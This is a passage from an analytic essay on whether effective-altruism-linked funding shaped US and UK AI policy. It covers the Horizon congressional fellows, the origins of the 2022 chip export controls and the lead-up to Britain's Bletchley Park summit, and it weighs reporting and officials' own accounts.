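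A donor who has no say over a fellow's tasks can still influence policy by deciding who gets the job, so selection is the most important stage. Spokespeople for Horizon and Open Philanthropy told Bordelon that neither group screened applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk, but these denials were incomplete. In the first call for applicants, Open Philanthropy said it would look for "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities". Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future deserve great moral weight. The organizers of the Technology Policy Fellowship added that they were particularly excited to support people who shared this focus, and their application form asked how applicants' plans aligned with the funder's goals.

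Bordelon found only a milder version of this language, which dated from August 2022 and also welcomed ideological diversity. Still, Horizon's selection process for its first class favored people who shared the funder's priorities. Horizon may have chosen later classes differently, and someone can share an interest in long-term risks without expecting AI to kill everyone.

### From salaries to influence

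Bordelon claimed more broadly that the network was pushing extinction risk to the top of Washington's agenda, perhaps drawing attention away from problems like bias and privacy, and perhaps benefiting OpenAI and Anthropic. The October article relied mostly on the judgment of named critics to support this claim. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would promote a licensing regime that only a few companies could satisfy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, feared that Congress would act on AI once and then lose interest. Both knew the field well, but both also wanted Congress to give its limited attention to other problems, and neither identified a bill that a fellow had changed.

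Licensing shows how hard it is to trace a policy to the funder. By October, Blumenthal had proposed a framework with Senator Josh Hawley that would require licenses for advanced AI, and his spokesperson would not say whether the Horizon fellow was helping with it. The senator could have taken the idea from the fellow, from Alstott's draft, which had been circulating since April, or from Altman, who had asked for licenses at Blumenthal's own hearing. Not all the companies with ties to the funder wanted licensing. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, said in June that he opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".

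The claim grew stronger as other people repeated it. Four days after Bordelon's article, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence" and that its fellows were directly influencing policy. The fellows were hardly covert, since Horizon published their names. But an outsider might have missed the route the money took, and David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, objected to that route.

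By late December, Bordelon was using stronger language himself. *DC vs. Silicon Valley* described effective altruists as "dominating" how the White House, Congress and think tanks approached AI. It quoted a biosecurity researcher who described "an epic infiltration" and spoke anonymously to avoid blowback from funders linked to the movement. Another anonymous researcher, afraid of losing funding, said that constant repetition was leading Washington to take existential risk for granted. Two more, who saw little evidence that AI would make biological attacks much more likely, worked for organizations that took the movement's money.

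The anonymous sources' fear is some evidence that the money discourages criticism. But because they are unnamed, readers can't check whether they had watched a fellow at work or had their own reasons to resent the funder. One named source, Nancy Connell, said her superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had pressed researchers to emphasize catastrophic biological risks in order to win Open Philanthropy grants. The center replied that its work on large-scale threats long predated the first grant. If Connell is right, the money changed what some scientists studied, but her account doesn't show that it changed what any senator wanted.

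In *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, Bordelon told a Politico colleague, Schreckinger (2023), how the money supposedly influences policy debate. In this account, Open Philanthropy seldom attaches many conditions beyond naming a subject. Think tanks find the money hard to refuse, people who consider the subject overrated keep quiet, and eventually everyone repeats the same thing. This is more believable than a story in which donors give orders, and it is compatible with everyone involved being sincere, as Bordelon thought most of them were.

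It also predicts more agreement than Bordelon found. Some RAND employees complained at an internal meeting about the think tank's links to the movement. The economist Robin Hanson had heard that effective altruists were "having trouble getting through" to policymakers, who found them arrogant and their requests enormous. Representative Ted Lieu was noncommittal when an advocate urged him to restrict open-source models, and in 2024 he told Politico that being scared of frontier models was not enough reason to legislate. By then, a campaign led by IBM and Meta had gained the upper hand in lobbying on AI.

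### Rival fellows in the same offices

Technology companies, like Open Philanthropy, helped pay for AI staff in Congress. Earlier in December, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) described six AI fellows whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science had placed in the Senate in October. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who also advised OpenAI, had suggested the program at a dinner in July. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35 percent of the program's funding, and Horizon contributed $150,000.

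Two of the six went to Heinrich and Rounds, who already had Horizon fellows, which makes any effect much harder to attribute. In December 2023 Rounds said that AI-assisted biological warfare kept him up at night, a concern effective altruists often raise. But he also refused to significantly slow American companies while China raced ahead, which suited the industry. Each group of funders could claim to have influenced part of his position, but he might have held all of it without either group.

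The practice also predated the 2023 debate. Winters (2022), in *Playing Both Sides*, discussed Politico's earlier finding that the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had indirectly paid White House science staff. Congress relies on such arrangements because it has few experts of its own. Irwin (2026) reported in Transformer that, as late as October 2026, no House member appeared to employ a personal staffer who worked only on AI. In an office without one, a well-informed fellow could have a lot of influence, so the small number of fellows offers little reassurance to anyone who distrusts their funders.

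### "A decent chance they've interacted with this community"

In December 2023 a VentureBeat reporter published an article about protecting model weights from theft, then read Bordelon's latest piece and realized that the experts in the VentureBeat article shared ties to effective altruism. The article centered on a RAND study that Open Philanthropy had helped fund, and all five of the study's authors had strong connections to the movement. Anthropic's security chief, whom the reporter had also interviewed, ran a book club for security specialists sympathetic to effective altruism.

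Sella Nevo, one of the five, did not find this surprising. Until recently, he said, effective altruists had been one of the main groups working on AI safety and security, so anyone with long experience in the field had probably met them. He also denied that he had influenced the security rules in President Biden's executive order. He said he had not known about the order, and its provisions on model weights followed commitments companies had made to the White House months before his study.

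Nevo's point about the size of the field is strong. Suppose that eight in ten experienced specialists had some tie to the movement. Officials who picked advisers purely for their experience would then mostly pick people with ties to it, and a reporter who mapped the connections would find many of them even if nobody had planned them. But the movement could still have influenced officials, because its donors had helped to create the field, and officials who consulted the only available experts would have absorbed those experts' priorities along with their knowledge.

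For a follow-up in January 2024, VentureBeat talked to people outside effective altruism. Marek Posard, a military sociologist at RAND, considered both the movement and its accelerationist rival unhelpful to policy, but said RAND's structure would not let anyone push an ideology. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, said that officials had been working on AI risks long before effective altruists "stumbled into Washington policymaking circles", and that nobody had duped them. Beall, who by then ran a company that sold AI testing to the government, was disputing both the network's importance and the idea that government had neglected the subject. Wanting to keep model weights secret is also a poor sign of belonging to the movement, because Cohere and AI21, two competitors of OpenAI and Anthropic, kept theirs secret for commercial reasons.

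### What would show an effect

The most direct evidence of the fellows' influence would be two versions of a bill with a fellow's edits between them, or emails in which a senator changed position after reading a fellow's memo. Simply comparing offices with and without fellows would mislead, because senators who already worry about AI are more likely to want one. Most Horizon fellows receive several offers and accept one, so a better comparison would be between the offices they join and the offices they turn down, which also wanted a fellow. If bills and hearing questions changed more in the offices that got a fellow than in those that didn't, the fellows would be a plausible cause.

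Nobody seems to have published such a study. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation for donors, emphasizes how many fellows found placements and stayed in public service. Those numbers can show whether the program trains officials, but not whether it changes laws. The closest thing to textual evidence concerns RAND rather than the fellows. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz matched the 2023 executive order to six recommendations in a RAND official's testimony and cited a report that RAND had supplied written drafts.

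Later reporting has mostly added more connections. In late 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. One had worked for Senator Jim Banks, who introduced a bill that August to give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. Banks's office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. A source close to Horizon said the fellows disagreed about export controls, and some had published essays against the movement's apocalyptic arguments.

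*Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) draws on government records that the newspaper obtained about Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director. Matheny joined the Biden White House in 2021 and hired Ben Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed it, so in this case taxpayers bore the cost. Buchanan later helped design the chip controls of October 2022. He told the newspaper that he had followed the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

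These records show how Buchanan got the job, but they don't support everything the headline implies. The Washington Examiner conceded that donors often support people who already agree with them. If that happened here, Open Philanthropy's money could explain why Matheny had an expert like Buchanan to hire, but not why Buchanan wanted to restrict chips.

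## What former Biden administration officials say

Ben Buchanan says he wanted to restrict chips because he had come to believe, before he entered government, that computing power would largely determine how fast AI improved. He worked at the White House from 2021 until President Biden left office in January 2025, and was Biden's special adviser on AI from 2023. He has since told his story at length on two podcasts, to the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein in The Ezra Klein Show's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025) and to Jordan Schneider in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* (January 2026).

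Several of his former colleagues have also given interviews. They agree that a few officials took AI seriously well before ChatGPT, but they differ over how much this influenced the October 2022 chip controls.

### How Buchanan came to care about compute

Buchanan studied hacking by governments before he studied AI. Around 2015 he decided that AI raised bigger questions, but he told ChinaTalk that he became convinced of its importance only between 2018 and 2020, as researchers worked out the scaling laws. Scaling laws describe how a language model's errors shrink as developers increase its size, training data and training compute. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by about the same proportion, so a laboratory can estimate the improvement before training a larger model.

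Buchanan found the strongest evidence that large investments would produce more capable machines in a 2020 paper on scaling laws by Dario Amodei and others who later founded Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-3 gave him more evidence in May 2020.

Someone could accept all this without fearing AI. A scaling law predicts how well a bigger model will guess the next word in a text. It's reasonable to conclude that whoever has the most chips will probably have the best AI, but a scaling law doesn't predict whether that AI would obey the people who built it.

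In 2021 a small group with similar views about compute arrived at the White House. Buchanan names Tarun Chhabra, Chris McGuire, Saif Khan, Teddy Collins and himself. He says Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, gave them "a lot of rope" when most people were thinking about COVID, Afghanistan and Ukraine.

The officials who wanted chip controls spent 2021 and 2022 getting them through the government. The work was slow because they were asking several agencies to cut China off from the products of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. In one meeting, someone addressed Buchanan as "Professor Buchanan" and told him that he had worked out the theory but the others were dealing with practice. Buchanan thinks some of this resistance was healthy.

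Buchanan says that the public began to pay attention only after ChatGPT came out, and that a 2023 New York Times article by Kevin Roose brought in more non-technical readers. He is proud that the administration took some of its biggest actions "before the whole world woke up".

But he also told ChinaTalk that the chip controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies". He said that officials justifying the controls talked about nuclear weapons and code-breaking before they considered very powerful AI, and that the CHIPS and Science Act had even less to do with AGI.

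This concession makes the controls easier to defend, since they could be worthwhile even if AI progress had stalled. It also makes them weaker evidence of what officials believed about AI. An official who expected nothing from AI could have supported the same rule just to keep China from designing better warheads on American chips.

### What his colleagues remember

McGuire spent almost three years on Biden's National Security Council. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, he told Sebastian Mallaby that in 2021 and 2022 he and his colleagues had a theory that the scaling laws would hold and AI would therefore improve exponentially. Some colleagues were certain of this, while McGuire thought it was a strong possibility but far from guaranteed. He said they all expected the chip controls to be worthwhile either way.

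Mallaby asked McGuire how they had ranked the risks. He answered that AI would improve military logistics, battlefield decisions, autonomous weapons and hacking, and that the leading country would also gain economically. McGuire's answer gave reasons to want better AI than China has, but no reason to worry about AI that nobody controls.

McGuire also traced the legal method to 2020, when the first Trump administration wanted to stop the Chinese company Huawei from spreading its 5G equipment. The administration found that it could block Huawei from buying chips made in Taiwan, because the factories there depended on American technology. Biden's officials applied the same logic to all of China, for certain types of chips. In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), Sullivan credits the Trump administration with another precedent, blocking China from obtaining the Dutch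 machines that make the most advanced chips. So by the time Buchanan's group arrived, the government had already used the basic tools against China for reasons that had little to do with advanced AI.

Chhabra led the National Security Council's work on technology. By September 2025, when he spoke in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he was head of national security policy at Anthropic, which supports the export controls. He recalled that the development of language models was "a big focus" in 2022, but that the easiest point for people to understand was that computers containing these chips could model nuclear explosions and help design weapons. He said this was true, but not on a scale that the controls would really affect. Schneider suggested that such uses account for perhaps one or two percent of the chips.

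If Chhabra remembers correctly, some of the people who wrote the controls cared more about another reason for them than the one the government emphasized most in public. Buchanan says that everything in the official justification was true. Both men could be right, because an accurate justification can leave out its authors' main concern.

In The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China* (August 2025), Sullivan said the original impetus was the common-sense view that the United States shouldn't give a serious competitor something it could use to gain a military advantage. He said generative AI and large language models "had an impact then" on how officials made that judgment. He makes it sound as if AI changed an existing China policy, whereas Buchanan makes AI sound like the reason for having one.

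Their jobs probably explain much of the difference. Buchanan dealt with chips and AI all day, while Sullivan also had to handle wars and the risk that Russia would use nuclear weapons. But Sullivan remembers that demonstrations of language models made an impression on him early in his time in office, before ChatGPT came out. In a 2024 speech at the War College, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, he said he had had to grapple with AI since taking the job.

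In ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan*, from November 2025, Sullivan explained why the export controls were less sweeping than they could have been. He worried that China would retaliate, wanted to leave ordinary commercial technology alone, and needed the support of American companies and allies. He called the result "small yard, high fence", meaning tight controls on a few technologies. The administration negotiated with allies over chipmaking equipment, although it could have forbidden them to sell anything with American content. Its 2022 rule also relied partly on how fast chips could exchange data with one another. Officials had to revise the rule because a company could reduce this speed and keep selling an otherwise powerful chip to China.

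Buchanan would have gone further and faster. The compromises suggest that the government as a whole did not share his urgency. If most senior officials had expected AI to transform military power within a few years, they would presumably have accepted more anger from allies and chipmakers.

Sullivan also puts little emphasis on extinction. He sorts AI's risks and opportunities into security, economics, society and "existential questions", and told The Cognitive Revolution that the last group was "too imponderable at the moment". When the host pressed him, he said he took such risks seriously but felt less equipped to answer them than to deal with immediate problems. He sets aside the risk of losing control of AI, but his security category does include cyber and biological attacks by terrorists and other groups, and a biological attack could kill on a catastrophic scale.

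### Did they act before the world woke up?

Recollections from 2025 and 2026 are less reliable because AI was widely known to be important by then, and people don't like to remember having missed it. Buchanan, Sullivan and the Commerce Department all explained themselves in public before ChatGPT came out, and those statements don't have this problem.

Buchanan's article *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong* appeared in Foreign Affairs in the summer of 2020, and Majalla later reprinted it. He argued that policymakers paid too much attention to data and algorithms and too little to compute. OpenAI had found that the compute used in the top AI projects grew by a factor of 300,000 between 2012 and 2018. Because the United States and its allies dominated chip design, chip factories and their equipment, they could slow China's AI development by restricting exports. The Biden administration adopted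 a very similar policy in October 2022, more than two years later.

Buchanan's article is more cautious than his later memories. He warned that controls on chips or equipment might bring diminishing returns, since a lack of Western competition could help China build its own industry. He still thought restricting equipment was probably the most promising approach. He didn't mention the scaling-laws paper, although he now calls it the strongest technical signal of that year. He may have thought it too technical for the magazine's readers. His main example was GPT-3, which he said needed the equivalent of 3,640 quadrillion calculations per second for a day.

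That comes to about 3 × 10²³ operations, roughly 1/300 of the level at which Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report to the government. Buchanan worked on both the chip controls and the order, and both used compute as the measure of AI. But in 2020 he wanted to measure compute because it gave the United States leverage over China. He warned in his article that America could lose its lead and that university researchers could no longer afford to take part, but wrote nothing there about AI escaping human control.

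Sullivan had been describing technology as a contest with rivals since at least July 2021. In a summit speech that month, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he warned of competitors dominating supply chains and gaining access to sensitive data.

In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project* (2022), delivered on September 16, three weeks before the export controls, Sullivan set the goal of the largest possible lead in advanced logic and memory chips. This replaced a policy of staying only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. He also cited the restrictions on Russia, which had begun taking chips from dishwashers for its military equipment, as proof that export controls could wear down an adversary.

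Sullivan said little about AI in the speech. He named three families of technology that would matter most over the next decade: computing, biotechnology and clean energy. AI was one of three examples within computing, after microelectronics and quantum information systems. He described computing advances as a source of scientific discovery, economic growth and military modernization, and didn't mention any danger from AI that its makers couldn't control. The speech therefore supports his account better than Buchanan's.

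The Commerce Department's reasons for the October 7 rule went beyond China's weapons programs. According to a summary by the law firm Thompson Hine, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022), the department said advanced chips and supercomputers improve data analysis, including through AI. China was also rapidly developing exascale supercomputers, which perform at least a billion billion calculations per second and have military uses. Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary responsible for export administration, added in a statement carried by Converge Digest that China used these capabilities to track its own citizens.

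One line in the department's background notes supports Chhabra's memory that officials were already thinking about advanced AI. The notes, in a copy posted by the American Economic Association (2022), mention restrictions placed on specific companies in the preceding months, which covered chips "essential for highly capable artificial intelligence applications". Officials had singled out AI chips at a time when most politicians had never used a chatbot.

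Buchanan's claim holds up well on compute and China. He made the argument in 2020, Sullivan adopted a version of it by September 2022, and the government acted on it before ChatGPT. None of this is evidence that the government was worried about losing control of AI. The administration's main measures on that subject, such as the reporting requirement and the AI Safety Institute, came about a year after ChatGPT, when much of the world was paying attention to AI.

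Some officials may still have had such worries in private. Transformer, citing a report by WIRED, traces the controls to a few people, including Chhabra, Buchanan and Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Matheny at least must have known the arguments about losing control. An official who believed them would have had little reason to put them in a regulation while trying to persuade chipmakers and foreign governments to accept it.

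In March 2025, Buchanan told Klein that part of the controls' appeal was that they could give the United States a lead, which it could ideally use for safety and for coordination, perhaps even with China. He described the part about safety as his own view. This reason would connect the China policy to the fear of catastrophe, but it appears in neither his 2020 article nor Sullivan's 2022 speech.

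Briefly's *Did America just lose the AI race to China?* reports that in 2022 Sullivan organized a classified simulation in the White House Situation Room of how an AI arms race with China might turn out. The possibilities included trade wars, real wars and the arrival of AGI. If the report is accurate, senior officials discussed AGI at about the time they were writing the controls, or soon afterward. The records could show whether they discussed it as a danger in itself or only as an advantage that China might gain first.

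### The view from the domestic side

In 2023 Buchanan began working with the chief of staff's office and the domestic policy staff, and in his account of this later work he describes a government responding to events. Biden told his staff that they couldn't move at the usual government pace on AI. Buchanan estimates that federal agencies hired more than a thousand people for the work over the next two years. He credits Biden, Sullivan and Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, with protecting him politically throughout.

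In this account, government's role is to manage what Buchanan calls tail risks, unlikely disasters that would affect everyone but that no company has enough reason to prevent. His examples are biological terrorism and cyberattacks. The AI Safety Institute worked on these and on AI accidents, and companies took part voluntarily. Buchanan considers only the requirement that developers share their safety test results close to regulation. One chief executive estimated that complying took about one day of one employee's time a year.

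The AI companies play a larger part in this account than in the one about chips. Buchanan told Klein that the companies mainly warned that something very powerful was coming sooner than the government thought, and that the government should prepare. He said they never lobbied him on detailed policy, except to ask for more electricity. He rejects the charge of regulatory capture because the companies didn't know the reporting requirement was coming and some disliked it.

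His interview with ChinaTalk complicates this a little. He said that the government knows more about biological weapons than AI companies do, and that the companies were the first to point this out. They wanted a lot of help, "which is why we created things like the AI Safety Institute". By his account, then, the government created at least one of the new institutions in response to a request from industry. This shows that the companies had some influence over what the government built, though an institute that tests models voluntarily is far from a license that keeps out competitors.

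In a clip that Klein played, the investor Marc Andreessen gave a very different account of the administration's plans. He said senior White House staff told him in May 2024 that two or three large companies would control AI under close regulation, and that start-ups would have no place in it. Buchanan had met Andreessen once but wasn't sure whether it was at that meeting. He pointed to the parts of the executive order that promoted competition, but admitted that the scaling laws favor big companies. Andreessen may have taken an official's forecast for a plan, but there is no public record of the conversation to check.

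### Civil rights and the problem of where to start

Another account from inside the same White House competes with Buchanan's story of early action. Alondra Nelson led the science office's work on the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which the office published on October 4, 2022, three days before the chip controls. The document set out protections against unsafe systems, discrimination by algorithms and abuse of personal data. It also called for people to know when an automated system was making decisions about them, and to be able to reach a human instead.

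If the administration's response to AI began with the *Blueprint*, it began before ChatGPT and addressed harms that AI was already causing. But the *Blueprint* had no legal force, unlike the chip rule. Someone who cared mainly about discrimination could fairly conclude that the government neglected AI's harms and used its legal powers against China.

Buchanan shares some of these concerns. When Klein asked him about government surveillance, he said that unchecked police use of AI could encroach on basic rights, and that the White House had asked the Justice Department to develop principles for AI in criminal justice. But when he describes the years before ChatGPT, he goes from scaling laws to chips and doesn't mention the *Blueprint*.

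The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites Klein's interview to support a harsher judgment. It argues that the supposed race to AGI lets governments "sit on their hands" while existing AI affects their citizens, and it calls the US government under both Biden and Trump the "chief enabler" of American companies in that race. The chip controls fit this description well, since they were meant to keep American AI ahead, but the reporting requirement fits it less well because it placed an obligation on the companies and gave them nothing in return.

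### Klein's objection

Klein agreed with Buchanan that AI able to do most cognitive work would probably arrive within a few years. But he was frustrated that people who believed this had so few ideas about what to do.

Klein pressed hardest on jobs. He said many college students were studying marketing, although AI could already do a lot of marketing work, and he could imagine unemployment among marketing graduates tripling. He asked what the White House had planned. Buchanan replied that officials had talked to economists, but had known that the problem wouldn't arrive during Biden's term and that any serious response would need Congress, so it was more of "an intellectual exercise" than a policy one. Klein said that policies begin as intellectual exercises, and that he would have liked to see some ideas ready. He jokingly asked why nobody had got Anthropic's Claude to write a list of options.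 Buchanan answered that the government's rules on using AI had prevented it, which Klein called "slightly damning".

Klein then asked whether the policy debate was "about anything". He wanted to know why nobody could explain what to do about such an important technology, except perhaps restrict chips. Buchanan said that officials should understand what they are doing before they act. He thought they could consistently see from the trends that powerful AI was coming without having a "14-point plan" for 2027. He said that restricting chips was unusual because it was a good idea in almost any future, and that the AI Safety Institute would help whoever had to make the later decisions. Ten days after the interview, Lee (2025) raised an objection similar to Klein's in *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*.

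Buchanan's defense is a good one for detailed rules. The administration spent months studying whether to restrict open-weight models and concluded in July 2024 that it didn't yet have the evidence to do so, and a hasty rule might well have been worse than none. But uncertainty is a poor excuse for not planning. Governments prepare for earthquakes and pandemics without knowing when they will come, and officials could have drafted a plan for mass unemployment without asking Congress to pass it.

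Sullivan came closer to accepting the criticism. He told ChinaTalk that the United States was basing its AI strategy on "hidden assumptions" about how fast the technology would advance. He wanted technologists and strategists to work out which measures made sense regardless of how soon AGI arrived, and which would have to change as they learned more.

Even the measure that Buchanan and his colleagues had ready depended on the untested assumption that the United States would not loosen its own chip controls. Sullivan admitted in an interview carried by TechYes that the Situation Room exercise had left out that possibility. According to McGuire, the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to sell China chips far more advanced than any Biden's officials had been willing to allow.

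## British accounts of how the Bletchley Park summit came about

Britain published its AI white paper on March 29, 2023, and about ten weeks later, in early June, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that the country would host a summit on AI safety. Accounts differ on what led the government from the white paper to the summit. Some credit Sunak's convictions or his wish for a legacy, and others credit his advisers, the heads of the AI laboratories, people linked to effective altruism, or Britain's search for a role after Brexit.

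### What changed after the white paper

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) is the fullest history of British AI policy. Anderljung was also the lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, so he took part in the debate the history describes.

In the white paper, Sunak's ministers kept Boris Johnson's policy of regulating how people use AI rather than the technology itself. They thought it was too early for specific rules on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. The next month the government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce. According to Ritchie and colleagues, its first purpose was to promote economic growth by giving Britain "sovereign capabilities" and spreading the use of safe and reliable models. Ministers turned it toward safety research only in June, under the technology investor Ian Hogarth, and later renamed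 it the Frontier AI Taskforce.

The law changed much less. A week before the summit, Sunak said that Britain would not rush to regulate, and the government's legislative program that November contained no AI bill. The New Statesman described his strategy as light regulation to attract the European headquarters of large AI companies, combined with a bid to lead the world on AI rules. Accounts of the summit therefore need to explain why the government became interested in testing models and in diplomacy, since Sunak never came to support strict regulation.

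The white paper also makes the change look more sudden than it probably was. The government had promised it in 2021 and published its main ideas in July 2022, before ChatGPT came out and before Sunak took office. Sunak could have been worried about AI in March and still have published a document mostly developed before he became worried.

### Who proposed a summit

The oldest written proposal for a summit came from a House of Lords committee in April 2018. The committee wanted Britain to bring countries together to discuss the ethical use of AI, starting with a global summit in London by the end of 2019. But it thought the real risks of AI were "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines. The summit it proposed, five years before Bletchley, had a different subject, and nobody has traced Sunak's decision to the committee's report.

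The other accounts center on May 24, 2023, when Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Ritchie and colleagues, citing a 2024 Politico report, write that the three visitors argued that Britain could lead an international summit. In TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), two unnamed people with knowledge of the meeting instead say that Sunak surprised his guests by raising the risks after a polite conversation about economic opportunities, and then invited them to a summit that Britain was planning for November.

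Both versions could be true if someone had suggested a summit to Sunak before the meeting, as Sebastian Mallaby's sources say Hassabis did. But TIME's sources recall Sunak asking at the meeting why the three had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, which came out six days later. Sunak may have seen a draft. Or the sources may have merged two memories, and if so, they could also have misdated the invitation.

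*Rishi Sunak mentions existential threats in talk with OpenAI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the joint statement from May 24. The government still defended the white paper in that statement as a deliberately agile response and did not announce a summit.

The best on-record testimony comes from Matt Clifford, a start-up investor and one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit. Six days after it ended, he told MPs that the prime minister had decided to hold it "in the summer" (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). Sunak announced the summit in early June, so this suggests that he decided shortly before then, which fits poorly with a plan that already existed on May 24. But Clifford was describing the state of the technology at the time and may not have meant to date the decision precisely. He also said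 he had arrived in the department only ten weeks before the hearing, long after the announcement.

The documents therefore show when Sunak announced the summit, but not who suggested it to him. Every account of who did relies on someone's memory, usually an unnamed person's. The timing is easier to understand. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers as being in a state of panic in June, just after hundreds of scientists and executives had warned of extinction. That would have been a good time to announce a summit.

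### Earlier warnings in Downing Street

Some former advisers say that Downing Street had heard warnings about AI risk for years. Dunn (2026) reports in *The silent coup*, a New Statesman investigation, that Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's chief adviser until November 2020, wore an OpenAI T-shirt on his first day at Downing Street in July 2019. Cummings also recruited scientists, including the neuroscientist James Phillips.

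In *Mind games*, Phillips (2023) recalls that his team often spoke to researchers at AI companies, who believed they were much closer to superintelligence than anyone was saying in public. Some were frightened because they didn't know how to control what they were building. The article appeared a few days before the summit and called for audits, limits on computing power and an international laboratory, so Phillips had a reason to emphasize the most alarming conversations. But it is also the only account by a named insider of warnings from before ChatGPT, and the government's promise in 2021 to assess long-term AI risks makes it more believable.

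Phillips is less convincing about the taskforce. He writes that the government set it up because it was worried about how fast AI was progressing. That reason fits the taskforce of June 2023 better than the one ministers had announced in April to promote growth.

His warnings to politicians weren't all about superintelligence either. In 2021 he told a group of MPs that AI models could carry someone else's politics, Dunn reports, and one MP asked him what AI was.

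Dunn interviewed dozens of people, most of whom would not be named. Henry de Zoete, the most important adviser in this part of the story, had worked with Cummings on the campaign to leave the European Union and with Altman in Silicon Valley. He arrived in Downing Street in 2022 and told Simon Case, the head of the civil service, that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned the White House that they did not fully understand what their models were doing. De Zoete arranged for the British government to get the same briefing, and in early 2023 Altman played Sunak a convincing deepfake of a voice.

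If Dunn's dates are right, Sunak had probably heard the laboratories' warnings before he published the white paper. In that case, the May meeting looks less like the event that changed his mind, and the warnings alone don't explain why he acted in June and not in March. Public alarm grew between those months, and perhaps a private worry became politically useful once voters and newspapers shared it.

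De Zoete's biography on the website of the Oxford Martin School, where he is now a visiting fellow, credits him with leading Britain's approach to AI, including the summit and the AI Safety Institute. Such biographies usually reflect what their subjects say about themselves, but Dunn's interviews also suggest that he led this work.

### Clifford, Hogarth and effective altruism

TIME reported in 2024 that Clifford helped design the taskforce in the spring of 2023, before he worked on the summit. He pointed out that governments had protocols for communicating with one another but, until that year, none for communicating with OpenAI and Anthropic. Clifford knew the heads of the leading laboratories and thought he could connect them with governments.

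Some of these relationships were financial. *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), by the campaign group The Citizens, reports that Hassabis and his DeepMind cofounder Mustafa Suleyman invested in Clifford's company, Entrepreneur First, in 2017. The American billionaire Reid Hoffman attended Entrepreneur First's board meetings. Patricia Clarke's profile *Matt Clifford* (2025) opens with Hoffman staying behind after a board meeting in the summer of 2022 and offering to show Clifford "something cool".

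These connections explain how Clifford came to understand the technology early and why he was an obvious choice to deal with the companies, but they don't show that his investors wanted a summit on extreme risks or asked him for one. Clifford joined Anthropic in 2026, after Sunak had become a paid adviser there, but neither appointment is evidence of what either man wanted in 2023.

Hogarth had made his views public before the government hired him. He signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause, and in an essay that spring he warned against the rush toward artificial general intelligence. Ritchie and colleagues quote him as writing, "We are not powerless to slow down this race."

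His first report as chair of the taskforce, published by the UK government, addresses a different problem, the lack of AI expertise in government. It quotes Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who had said that nobody in government could get AI right. The report argues that this must change if society is to cope with AI's rate of progress, and describes the taskforce's efforts to recruit researchers. Hogarth may have changed his mind about slowing the race, but his new job is enough to explain the change in focus, since he could hire experts but had no power to stop a laboratory in San Francisco.

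The government announced Hogarth's appointment in June, after it had announced the summit, so his work as chair can't be the reason for holding it. But he was an investor who had just signed the pause letter, and choosing him suggests that Downing Street was by then interested in more than growth.

Critics attributed these choices to the influence of effective altruism. The best-known version of this charge is Laurie Clarke's September 2023 Politico investigation, *How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans*. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* cites the investigation to support the view that concern about extinction has often drawn attention away from the harm that corporate control of AI already causes.

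A month later, The Citizens' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) reported that the taskforce included effective altruists. The Citizens had analyzed the members' backgrounds and suggested that they might put private interests ahead of public safety. Byline Times (2023) published the investigation along with the government's position that Hogarth was responsible for identifying and addressing any conflicts of interest.

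The experts' backgrounds are weaker evidence of influence here than the fellows' were in Washington, where some fellows had started work before ChatGPT came out. Most of the taskforce's experts joined after Sunak had announced the summit, so their work there could have influenced its agenda but not his decision to hold it. Their presence does show whose expertise the government valued. In Dunn's account, the people who reached Sunak early were a veteran of the Brexit campaign and the chief executive of OpenAI. Effective altruists had helped make AI safety a subject that such people talked about, but that influence is less direct than the charge implies.

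The companies also wanted different things. A former official told Dunn that Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister who was then Meta's chief lobbyist, complained about the focus on safety. "You're putting people off AI," the official remembers him saying.

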